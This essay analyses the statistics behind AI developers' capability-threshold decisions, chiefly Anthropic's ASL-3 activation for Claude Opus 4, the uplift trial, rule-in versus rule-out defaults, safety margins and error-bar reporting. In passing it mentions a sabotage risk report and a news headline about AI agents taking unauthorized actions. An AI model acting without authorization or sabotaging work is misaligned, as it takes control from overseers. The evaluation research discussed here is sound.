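Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that tie safeguards to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had not applied these safeguards to any earlier model. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the launch the policy's first real test.

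Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold for those protections. Anthropic's policy still required them if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

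### An uplift of 2.53

One test was a small trial of uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than without it. Anthropic's system card, its report on testing the model, describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

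| Group | Average score | Uplift (ratio to control) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

According to the card, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The estimate for Opus 4 is below 2.8, so by itself it would clear the model. Anthropic nevertheless judged the estimate too close to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold, though it concluded that the smaller Sonnet 4 had not. Anthropic also had other evidence. According to its report on the decision, Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks.

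The card's account of the trial doesn't explain what the ± means. It could be the standard deviation of individual scores, the half-width of a 95% interval or the standard error. Whichever it is, the error of the ratio is roughly

SE(ln uplift) = √[(SE_control/control score)² + (SE_model/model score)²].

With nine people in each group, this gives the following 95% intervals for the uplift.

| Meaning of ± | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
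|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.95 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The last reading is unlikely, because it implies that individual scores varied almost as much as a scale from 0% to 100% allows. All three intervals for Opus 4 include 2.8, so Anthropic was right that the trial could not settle the matter. With the same scores, the trial would have needed about 120 people per group to bring the upper limit below 2.8 if the ± is a standard deviation, or about 270 if it is the half-width of a 95% interval. Most of the error comes from the control group, whose average is small compared with its uncertainty, so adding people who didn't use Claude would have helped most.

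The levels are also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, could not tell where the levels came from, and pointed out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, the largest possible uplift over that control group is 4, so the trial could never have reached the upper level. The card gives a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, but if that means an average score of 80%, the ratio is only 3.2.

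### Ruling in and ruling out

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations, which are meant to show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in evaluations, which are meant to show that it has crossed one. Most of its tests are rule-out evaluations. Ruling in is harder and typically requires trials with people, which few developers ran at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

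A test can rule a threshold out only if the whole interval is below it, and rule it in only if the whole interval is above it. When the threshold lies inside the interval, the result doesn't show whether the model has reached it.

Suppose a developer regards a model as dangerous if its true score on a certain kind of task is above 50%, and the model scores 45% on a test with 50 items. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 59%. With the same score on about 380 items, the upper limit would fall to 50%. If the model's true score were 45%, the developer would need about 780 items to have an 80% chance of ruling out the threshold.

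On the 50-item test, 18 or fewer correct answers rule the threshold out, and 32 or more rule it in. With 19 to 31 correct, the outcome depends on the developer's default. The developer could apply safeguards unless the test rules the threshold out, or apply them only if the test rules it in. The table shows how often each rule would lead to safeguards.

| Model's true score | Safeguards unless ruled out | Safeguards only if ruled in |
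|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | Almost never |
| 45% | 87% | 0.5% |
| 55% | 99.5% | 13% |
| 70% | Almost always | 86% |

For models near the threshold, whether safeguards apply depends far more on the choice of default than on the model's ability. The default also affects how developers test. If safeguards apply only after a positive finding, a developer can avoid them by running small tests, which rarely produce one. If safeguards apply until a test rules the threshold out, a developer who finds them costly has a reason to pay for a larger test.

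Even with a larger sample, it would be harder to conclude that a model adds substantial risk than that it adds little. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on the usual biology benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the benchmarks leave out many real-world obstacles. Under GRADE, that gap would count as indirectness.

### Safety margins

A developer can also leave a safety margin by setting the limit on a test below the level it considers dangerous. The margin might allow for random error, for testers who fail to bring out a model's full ability, or for progress before the next test. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

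Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a numerical margin of this last kind, a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently training uses it. The buffer proved hard to apply. Anthropic admitted in October 2024, in a statement still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer and that staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It dropped the number that month because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

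A margin for random error is much easier to calculate because it follows from the size of the test. With a limit of 50%, the margin is about 14 points for a test of 50 items, 5 points for 380 and 3.5 points for 780. A fixed margin of 5 points would be too small for the 50-item test and larger than necessary for the 780-item test.

If 5 is the level that matters in the Opus 4 trial, the gap between 2.8 and 5 gives a model with an estimate below 2.8 some margin for error. But Anthropic stated a different reason for caution. It considered a written plan a weak proxy for real-world success, and adopted a similar limit anyway "to be conservative".

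### Statistical error in the frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. In it, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk from their models is low. The policy contains no rule for confidence intervals and no numerical safety margin, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

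The policy does give numbers for one threshold, on AI research and development (R&D). A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. The baseline is the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. An estimate based on as few as three generations could easily be imprecise, but the policy includes no method for handling that imprecision.

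OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, uses "indicative thresholds", test scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level, and OpenAI's safety advisers then weigh all the evidence. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, sets "alert thresholds" on early warning tests so that staff can respond before a model reaches a critical level, which provides a safety margin for progress between tests. Neither company's 2025 framework includes a formula for the margin or a rule for which end of a confidence interval has to clear the threshold.

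Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This is a more basic problem than a missing rule for statistical error, because nobody can check whether an interval crosses a threshold that has no number.

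One reason to leave such rules out is that a decision usually draws on several tests, expert interviews and observations of the model in use, which no single interval can summarize. In 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with an overall argument, partly because the old tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold required. A developer can still report an interval for each test that has one, and say in advance whether an uncertain result will count for or against safeguards.

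### Threshold decisions in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D threshold, but said the possibility was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. The judgment required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released Opus 4.5, so it did not have to resolve the uncertainty before acting.

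Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so a bigger sample can make an estimate more precise but less relevant to the next decision.

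The rewrite also weakened the link between thresholds and action. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace of development.

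OpenAI paused some work in August 2026 after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026).

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reported that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The company kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model. For cybersecurity, it chose a wider safety margin and so continued to block some harmless requests.

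The AI R&D threshold caused more disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot calculate the uncertainty.

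On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that the decision was based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading. A forecast also has a range of uncertainty, but the policy's wording, "observe or expect", seems to call for a best estimate, without requiring either end of that range to clear the threshold.

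### Acting on imprecise evidence

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Low certainty usually leads to a weak recommendation, one that many well-informed patients might reasonably decline. But GRADE's guidance describes five situations in which a strong recommendation can be justified despite low or very low certainty:

- A treatment may save a patient whose life is in danger.
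- The benefit of a treatment is uncertain, but its harm or cost is certain, which supports a strong recommendation against it.
- Two treatments may be equally effective, and one is clearly safer or cheaper.
- Two treatments are clearly equally effective, and one may be more dangerous or expensive.
- A treatment may cause catastrophic harm, which again supports a strong recommendation against it.

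Releasing Opus 4 without extra safeguards most resembles the last situation. The evidence that the model could substantially help an attacker was weak, but the possible harm was enormous. Ho and Berg similarly did not think that existing tests provided strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified because the tests could not rule this out.

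A rough calculation supports them. If all values of the uplift were equally plausible on a logarithmic scale before the trial, and the ± is a standard deviation, the trial leaves about a 29% chance that the true uplift is above 2.8. Safeguards are then worthwhile if the harm they would be expected to prevent when the uplift is above 2.8 is more than about 3.5 times their cost. That condition seems easy to meet for protections aimed only at a narrow set of weapons-related requests.

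The objection is that an imprecise test can trigger safeguards or delay for a model that doesn't need them. In the example with 50 items, this happens 87% of the time to a model with a true score of 45%. Even narrow safeguards have drawbacks. Anthropic reported that its filters add a moderate amount of computation and may occasionally block legitimate questions, which could hinder researchers who work on vaccines or other defenses. A measure such as a long pause has large, fairly certain drawbacks and an uncertain benefit. GRADE's second situation would then support a strong recommendation against the pause, unless the possible catastrophe is bad enough to outweigh those drawbacks.

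If a developer applies safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, other companies and governments learn little from this about whether the danger is real. Anthropic said its uncertainty made for a "weak external case" for action across the industry.

These objections are strongest against burdensome measures, and they don't show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4. Its safeguards were narrow and reversible, and waiting for a larger trial before applying them would have exposed the public to the risk in the meantime. The same 29% could justify a filter on weapons questions without justifying a year's delay in releasing the model. A developer can also limit unnecessary precaution by setting a date for a larger test and saying what result would lead it to remove the safeguards.

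### Rating the claim that the threshold was not reached

In the ratings below, the uplift trial's sample counts as large enough if it could reliably show that a true uplift of half the threshold is below the threshold. If the ± is a standard deviation, this takes about 7 people per group for a threshold of 2.8 and about 5 for a threshold of 5. If the ± is the half-width of a 95% interval, it takes about 16 and 12 people per group, respectively. For the imaginary test, the sample should reliably show that a true score of 40% is below 50%, which takes about 190 items.

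| Result | Claim | Threshold | 95% interval | Crosses threshold? | Large enough sample? | Levels down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, ± is a standard deviation | Uplift is below the lower level | 2.8 | 1.8 to 3.6 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Opus 4, ± is a 95% half-width | The same | 2.8 | 1.4 to 4.4 | Yes | No | 2 |
| Opus 4, ± is a standard deviation | Uplift is below the upper level | 5 | 1.8 to 3.6 | No | Yes | 0 |
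| Opus 4, ± is a 95% half-width | The same | 5 | 1.4 to 4.4 | No | No | 1 |
| Sonnet 4, ± is a standard deviation | Uplift is below the lower level | 2.8 | 1.2 to 2.5 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Sonnet 4, ± is a 95% half-width | The same | 2.8 | 0.95 to 3.0 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 45% on 50 items | True score is below the limit | 50% | 31% to 59% | Yes | No | 2 |
| 45% on 400 items | The same | 50% | 40.1% to 49.9% | No | Yes | 0 |

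The claim that matters for Opus 4 is that its uplift was below 2.8. If the ± is a standard deviation, confidence in that claim drops by one level. The upper limit of 3.6 is above the acceptable uplift but well below 5, so "likely below 2.8" is defensible. If the ± is a 95% half-width, lowering confidence by a second level seems right because the upper limit of 4.4 is close to 5. Fieller's method, another standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio, gives an upper limit of about 5.4.

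Anthropic's conclusion about Sonnet 4 has high certainty if the ± is a standard deviation and moderate certainty if it is the half-width of a 95% interval. One sentence in the system card defining the ± would settle which rating applies.

The hypothetical score of 45% on 50 items drops two rating levels because the true score could be 59%, which would reverse the conclusion about danger. On 400 items, the same score barely keeps its high rating, because one more correct answer would push the upper limit past 50%.

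## Missing error bars and proposals for reporting them

Several ratings so far depended on guesses about missing information, such as what the ± means in the Claude Opus 4 system card. Such gaps are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

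### How often uncertainty is missing

The review covers papers from six leading conferences up to 2024. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers by keyword, used a language model to discard irrelevant ones and had 29 experts check and review the rest. The 16% includes benchmarks with any error bar or statistical test, correct or not, so the share with a sound confidence interval is probably lower. If the 445 benchmarks were a random sample of those published, the 95% interval around the 16% would run from 13% to 20%.

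The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three developers' reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed then available. All three gave results for versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included labelled confidence intervals for those results, but OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 did not.

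Error bars had become more common by 2026, according to Ian Arawjo's blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, but most showed standard errors and many had no clear label. The bars on Scale AI's leaderboard were labeled only as a "range". METR's time horizon chart was the only one Arawjo had come across with 95% intervals. Arawjo looked informally at charts on social media and company websites, so these observations don't establish how common each practice is.

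Anthropic described the error bars on some recent results as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo points out that this leaves unclear whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals. The wording also suggests that the bars cover only variation between answers to the same problem. If so, they apply to those particular problems and are too short for a claim about similar problems in general.

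### What a reader can rebuild from a bare score

Readers can calculate a cautious confidence interval from just a score and an item count. If the items are independent and each is scored between 0 and 1, the standard error for new items of the same kind is at most about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the mean score and n is the number of items. This holds even if graders give partial credit or the score averages several runs. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, an early example of published intervals, used this formula throughout. Miller notes that the report's intervals were therefore too wide for tests with partial credit.

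The limit no longer holds if items come in clusters, and Miller thinks the Llama 3 intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow for that reason. Reporting the number of clusters solves part of the problem. MGSM, for example, has ten versions of each of its 250 problems. For a model that scores 78%, the standard error is 0.8 points if all 2,500 questions are independent and 2.6 points if each problem counts only once. Miller's estimate, which accounts for clustering, is 1.5 points. A reader who knows only the number of questions would have no reason to suspect that the error could be three times as large.

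Omitting error bars loses more information when scores are compared. In the Llama 3 table that Chandrahas reanalyzed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89.9% on MMLU and GPT-4o scored 89.1%, both on 14,042 questions. The following intervals are all compatible with those two scores.

| How the models' answers relate | Questions that only one model got right | 95% interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead (points) |
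|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o was right only where Claude was | 0.8% | +0.65 to +0.95 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 9.4% | +0.3 to +1.3 |
| Unrelated | 18.8% | +0.1 to +1.5 |
| At least one model was right on every question | 21.0% | +0.04 to +1.56 |

Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the third interval, the ordinary unpaired one, is probably too wide. It is a safe choice if the questions are independent. Rounding scores to one decimal place could also change the lead by up to 0.1 points, which matters when the lead is this small.

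The interval for the fixed set of questions can't be rebuilt without results from repeated runs. Chandrahas adds that the Llama 3 table doesn't show whether Meta tested the rival models itself or copied their developers' figures. Different test conditions could easily produce a gap of 0.8 points, but under GRADE that would count as a problem other than imprecision.

### What the proposals require

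Miller proposes reporting the number of questions in each benchmark, and the number of clusters if there are any, with the standard error in parentheses below each score. A second table would give the paired difference between models, with its standard error, 95% interval and correlation. A GRADE rater who has chosen a threshold could use the second table directly.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, designed with advice from 23 experts. At minimum, a report must give a standard error, or a confidence interval and its confidence level. For full credit, it must also give the number of runs. Unusually, STREAM also covers thresholds, requiring developers to say which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability.

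STREAM doesn't require reports to specify which sources of error an interval covers. In its example text, an invented model scores 47.3% over ten runs, with an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, or 5.2 points to either side. The example also gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points, which over ten runs would produce a close match of 5.1 points (1.96 × 8.2/√10). The interval therefore seems to include only variation between runs, but many readers would apply it to the capability in general.

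The US standards institute NIST published broader draft guidance in January 2026 and took comments on it until the end of March, as *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced. The draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what a benchmark covers, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

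In July, the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union followed with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The document recommends several trials per item, a power analysis where possible, and complete logs. It doesn't cover tests of agents, trials of human uplift or the interpretation of results, so it would not have settled most of the difficult ratings in earlier sections.

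| Proposal | Number of items | Uncertainty of each score | Number of runs | Clusters and paired differences | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Yes | Standard error | No | Yes | No |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Yes | Standard error or interval | For full credit | No | Yes |
| Bean and colleagues | Yes, with a justification of the power | Any uncertainty estimate | No | No | No |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Power analysis where possible | Standard error or interval | Yes | No | No |

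All four are voluntary. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about error bars, but they can answer no if they give a reason.

Software makes this advice easier to follow. Inspect, a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, has a built-in function for computing standard errors that Miller says is correct. Chandrahas' evalci takes a table with one row per item and model, and returns the difference between two models with a 95% interval, a p-value and the number of items. It also reads the output of two widely used testing programs.

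A third program, evalstats, chooses a statistical method based on the type and amount of data. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo (2026) describes how it works in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and notes that two popular commercial tools, Weave and promptfoo, offered no measure of uncertainty.

### Standard errors or 95% intervals?

Miller prefers standard errors for single scores because they are compact and common in other sciences. In a blog post, Arawjo accepts printing them but objects to drawing them as error bars. A bar extending one standard error to each side covers the true value only about 68% of the time, but many readers assume it almost always does. Readers also can't safely double the bar to get a 95% interval for small tests, because the usual formula fails there.

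But 95% bars also mislead people. If the 95% bars of two independent, equally precise scores just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, so requiring a gap between the bars is much stricter than the usual 5% test. If bars of one standard error just touch, the p-value is about 0.16.

When two models' scores on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, as is common, the p-value for touching standard-error bars falls to about 0.05. The supposedly misleading bars then give roughly the right answer, but only by coincidence. Publishing an interval for the difference is better.

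*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference between two models only when their intervals don't overlap. With 95% intervals and uncorrelated scores, this rule needs about two thirds more questions than a direct test of the difference to reach 80% power. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, it needs almost three times as many as a paired test. The rule protects against false positives, but the extra questions add a lot to the cost of an evaluation when each question is expensive.

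For a GRADE rating of a single score, a 95% interval is more convenient than a standard error because the rater compares the interval's ends with the threshold. A standard error is nearly as useful if the test is large and the number is clearly labeled.

### Frequentist or Bayesian methods?

The choice between confidence intervals and Bayesian credible intervals matters most when data are scarce or come in several layers, such as runs within tasks within subjects. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's software for hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate all the layers together. If a subject has only three tasks and the AI system fails all of them, a hierarchical model moves the estimate for that subject towards the results for other subjects. This makes the estimate more stable, but it relies on the assumption that the subjects are similar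 enough for results in one to inform the estimate for another.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to changes in the available data. Methods that ignored the hierarchical structure gave biased estimates and could make AI models look significantly different when they weren't. Hierarchical models are still largely absent from AI evaluation, according to the paper.

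NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends mixed models, a related method that does not require Bayesian statistics. These models estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. On data from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, the mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. They also rely on more assumptions, but evaluators can check some of these against the data.

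The main objection to Bayesian methods is that the prior can influence the result. A developer who starts out confident that its model is safe will get a lower estimated failure rate from a small test than a skeptic would from the same data. Publishing the prior, along with the result under a neutral one, lets readers see how much the choice matters. With thousands of independent items, the prior hardly matters, and Bayesian and frequentist intervals nearly coincide.

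In the paper on evalstats, Arawjo judges every method, Bayesian or not, by how it performs in simulations. In those simulations, the Bayesian method for paired results that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples gets worse beyond about 125 items. No single method seems to be best for every sample size.

Bayesian methods also suit tests that continue until their results are precise enough. *Don't Pass@k* proposes collecting more answers until the credible interval reaches a width chosen in advance. This is much safer than stopping as soon as one model is clearly ahead. Stopping then would exaggerate that model's lead, just as stopping the bisoprolol trial early probably exaggerated the drug's benefit.

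### Can error bars give false assurance?

Skeptics can argue that precise-looking intervals distract from larger errors. Only 17.1% of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues used random sampling to choose their items, so most intervals for "questions of this kind" rest on an unchecked assumption that the items are representative. Question format can also hide differences between models. OpenAI's report gave both o3 and the earlier o1 a score of 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question. Reed and colleagues describe a harder version that the test's makers used later, in which a model has to find all the correct choices. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An error bar on the 59% would not have revealed this difference.

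AI judges are another source of hidden error. Many researchers check a judge against a few human grades, report high agreement and then analyze the judge's scores as if people had given them. In simulations, Arawjo found that this produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

An interval can include this kind of error if researchers measure it. Prediction-powered inference, the method in evalstats, uses a small set of human grades to estimate the judge's bias and subtracts it. Suppose a judge passes 70% of 1,000 answers. On 50 further answers that people also grade, it passes four that people fail and fails one that people pass, so it is too generous by 3 in 50, or 6 points. The corrected pass rate is 64%. In the simplest version of the method, its standard error is

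√(judge variance/1,000 + variance of the judge's errors/50) = √(0.21/1,000 + 0.096/50) ≈ 0.046.

The naive interval is 67% to 73%, and the corrected interval is 55% to 73%. The corrected interval is still narrower than the one from the 50 human grades alone, which would extend about 13 points to either side of the estimate.

Reducing bias can also make a result less precise. The International Network advises evaluators to adjust prompts on one set of items and calculate the final score on another, and suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for the adjustments. On a 500-item benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 items for the score, which makes the interval about twice as wide as one based on all 500. The Network calls these shares a rule of thumb and accepts a smaller share for adjustments when a benchmark is large.

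The skeptics are right that an interval doesn't account for the errors it leaves out, which is a reason to state which errors it covers. Omitting it would hide the random error without making the bias any easier to see.

### Cost and secrecy

Calculating an interval from existing results takes almost no extra work. The expense that developers may object to comes from adding items and runs, and the International Network acknowledges that it is an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. But a developer who can afford only one run on 50 items can still publish the wide interval that those results support.

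Keeping the questions secret is a more serious concern, because published questions can end up in training data and questions about biological weapons may help an attacker. But reporting the numbers of items, clusters and runs reveals almost nothing about the questions, and even item-level results don't have to reveal them. A file with anonymous item numbers and a 1 or 0 for each model is enough for a paired comparison, and adding anonymous cluster numbers would allow the correction for related items.

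When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. NIST's programme with secret test data is another option. PYMNTS reports that outside researchers can contribute a data set and get back results for leading models on it. This could produce paired intervals for several models without any developer seeing the questions.

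Neither objection explains why so many benchmarks with public questions and thousands of items have no error bars. Habit and lack of statistical training are more likely reasons. Developers also have an incentive to leave out an interval that would show an advertised lead to be a statistical tie. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* concludes that the statistical tools already exist but are used unevenly.

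### Rating a result that has no interval

A result can be precise even if it is reported without an interval. The 20-point gap between the best and worst models in the Llama 3 table is precise enough for almost any purpose, although the table has no error bars. A rater should therefore rebuild the interval if possible, using the Wilson interval for one score and the unpaired interval for a comparison, and then follow the usual steps. If the items behind a single score are closely related, the rater should calculate the Wilson interval with the number of clusters instead of the number of items.

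If the rebuilt interval does not cross the threshold, the rater leaves certainty unchanged unless the sample is too small or the items may be clustered. If the interval crosses it, the rater lowers certainty and notes whether item-level results could change the rating. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points is below the MID of 1 point, so the claim is that there is little or no difference. The unpaired interval extends to 1.5 points, which crosses the MID, so the rater lowers certainty by one level. Item-level results would prevent this only if the two models' answers were extremely similar.

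When a report omits the number of items, a rater can sometimes work out the smallest number that fits the published percentages, as with the 359 attempts for Claude Mythos 5.2. If the claim holds even at that number, it can keep its certainty rating. Otherwise, lowering the rating by one level is a reasonable default, because nobody can show that the interval clears the threshold. Lowering it by two levels is appropriate if a plausible sample size would allow the opposite conclusion. A suspicion that the developer hid unfavorable results belongs under publication bias, and lowering the rating for imprecision as well would count the same problem twice.

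A report needs to contain the following for someone else to rate its imprecision:

- the claim, and the threshold the developer chose before seeing the results
- the number of items, the number of clusters and how the items are related
- the number of runs, and whether the score is their average or the best of them
- a 95% interval, the method behind it and the sources of error it covers
- for comparisons, an interval for the difference and anonymous item-level results
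- the number of models, versions and benchmarks the developer compared, including any left out of the report
- for tests with an AI judge, the number of human grades and any correction for the judge's bias
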